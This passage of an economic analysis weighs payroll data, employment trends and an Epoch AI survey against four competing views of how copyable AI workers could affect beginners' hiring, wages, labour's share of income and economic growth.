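The payroll data fit the view that copying a model does not reproduce a worker especially well, because copies that lack experience of the firm should compete with beginners before they compete with people who know the firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on skills learned through practice, even after adjusting for education. But a general hiring freeze would also hurt beginners most, so the age pattern can't confirm this view.

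Weaker hiring of beginners fits the prediction that pay will fall to the cost of running a copy of an AI worker, but pay itself hasn't yet fallen in the payroll data. This doesn't rule the prediction out, because employers tend to cut hiring before wages, and in Hanson's model pay rises until machines can do most jobs. A fall in labour's share of income wouldn't settle whether pay will collapse or people will keep well-paid work, since both views allow for it.

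Total employment has grown, and so have jobs where AI mainly helps people, which supports the view that people keep well-paid work. This evidence is strongest for the present, when agents usually do part of a job, and much weaker for what would happen if they could do all of it.

The evidence on jobs does not support the view that copying speeds up growth. It is only weak evidence against it, because an acceleration that began inside AI research could take years to reach the rest of the economy. If growth did reach the 10% a year that Amodei thinks possible, Ide's loss of 0.35 points would hardly be noticeable.

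Epoch AI's survey fits all four views. All four imply that AI will take over tasks that people used to give to colleagues, and the survey didn't collect data on what happened to those colleagues.
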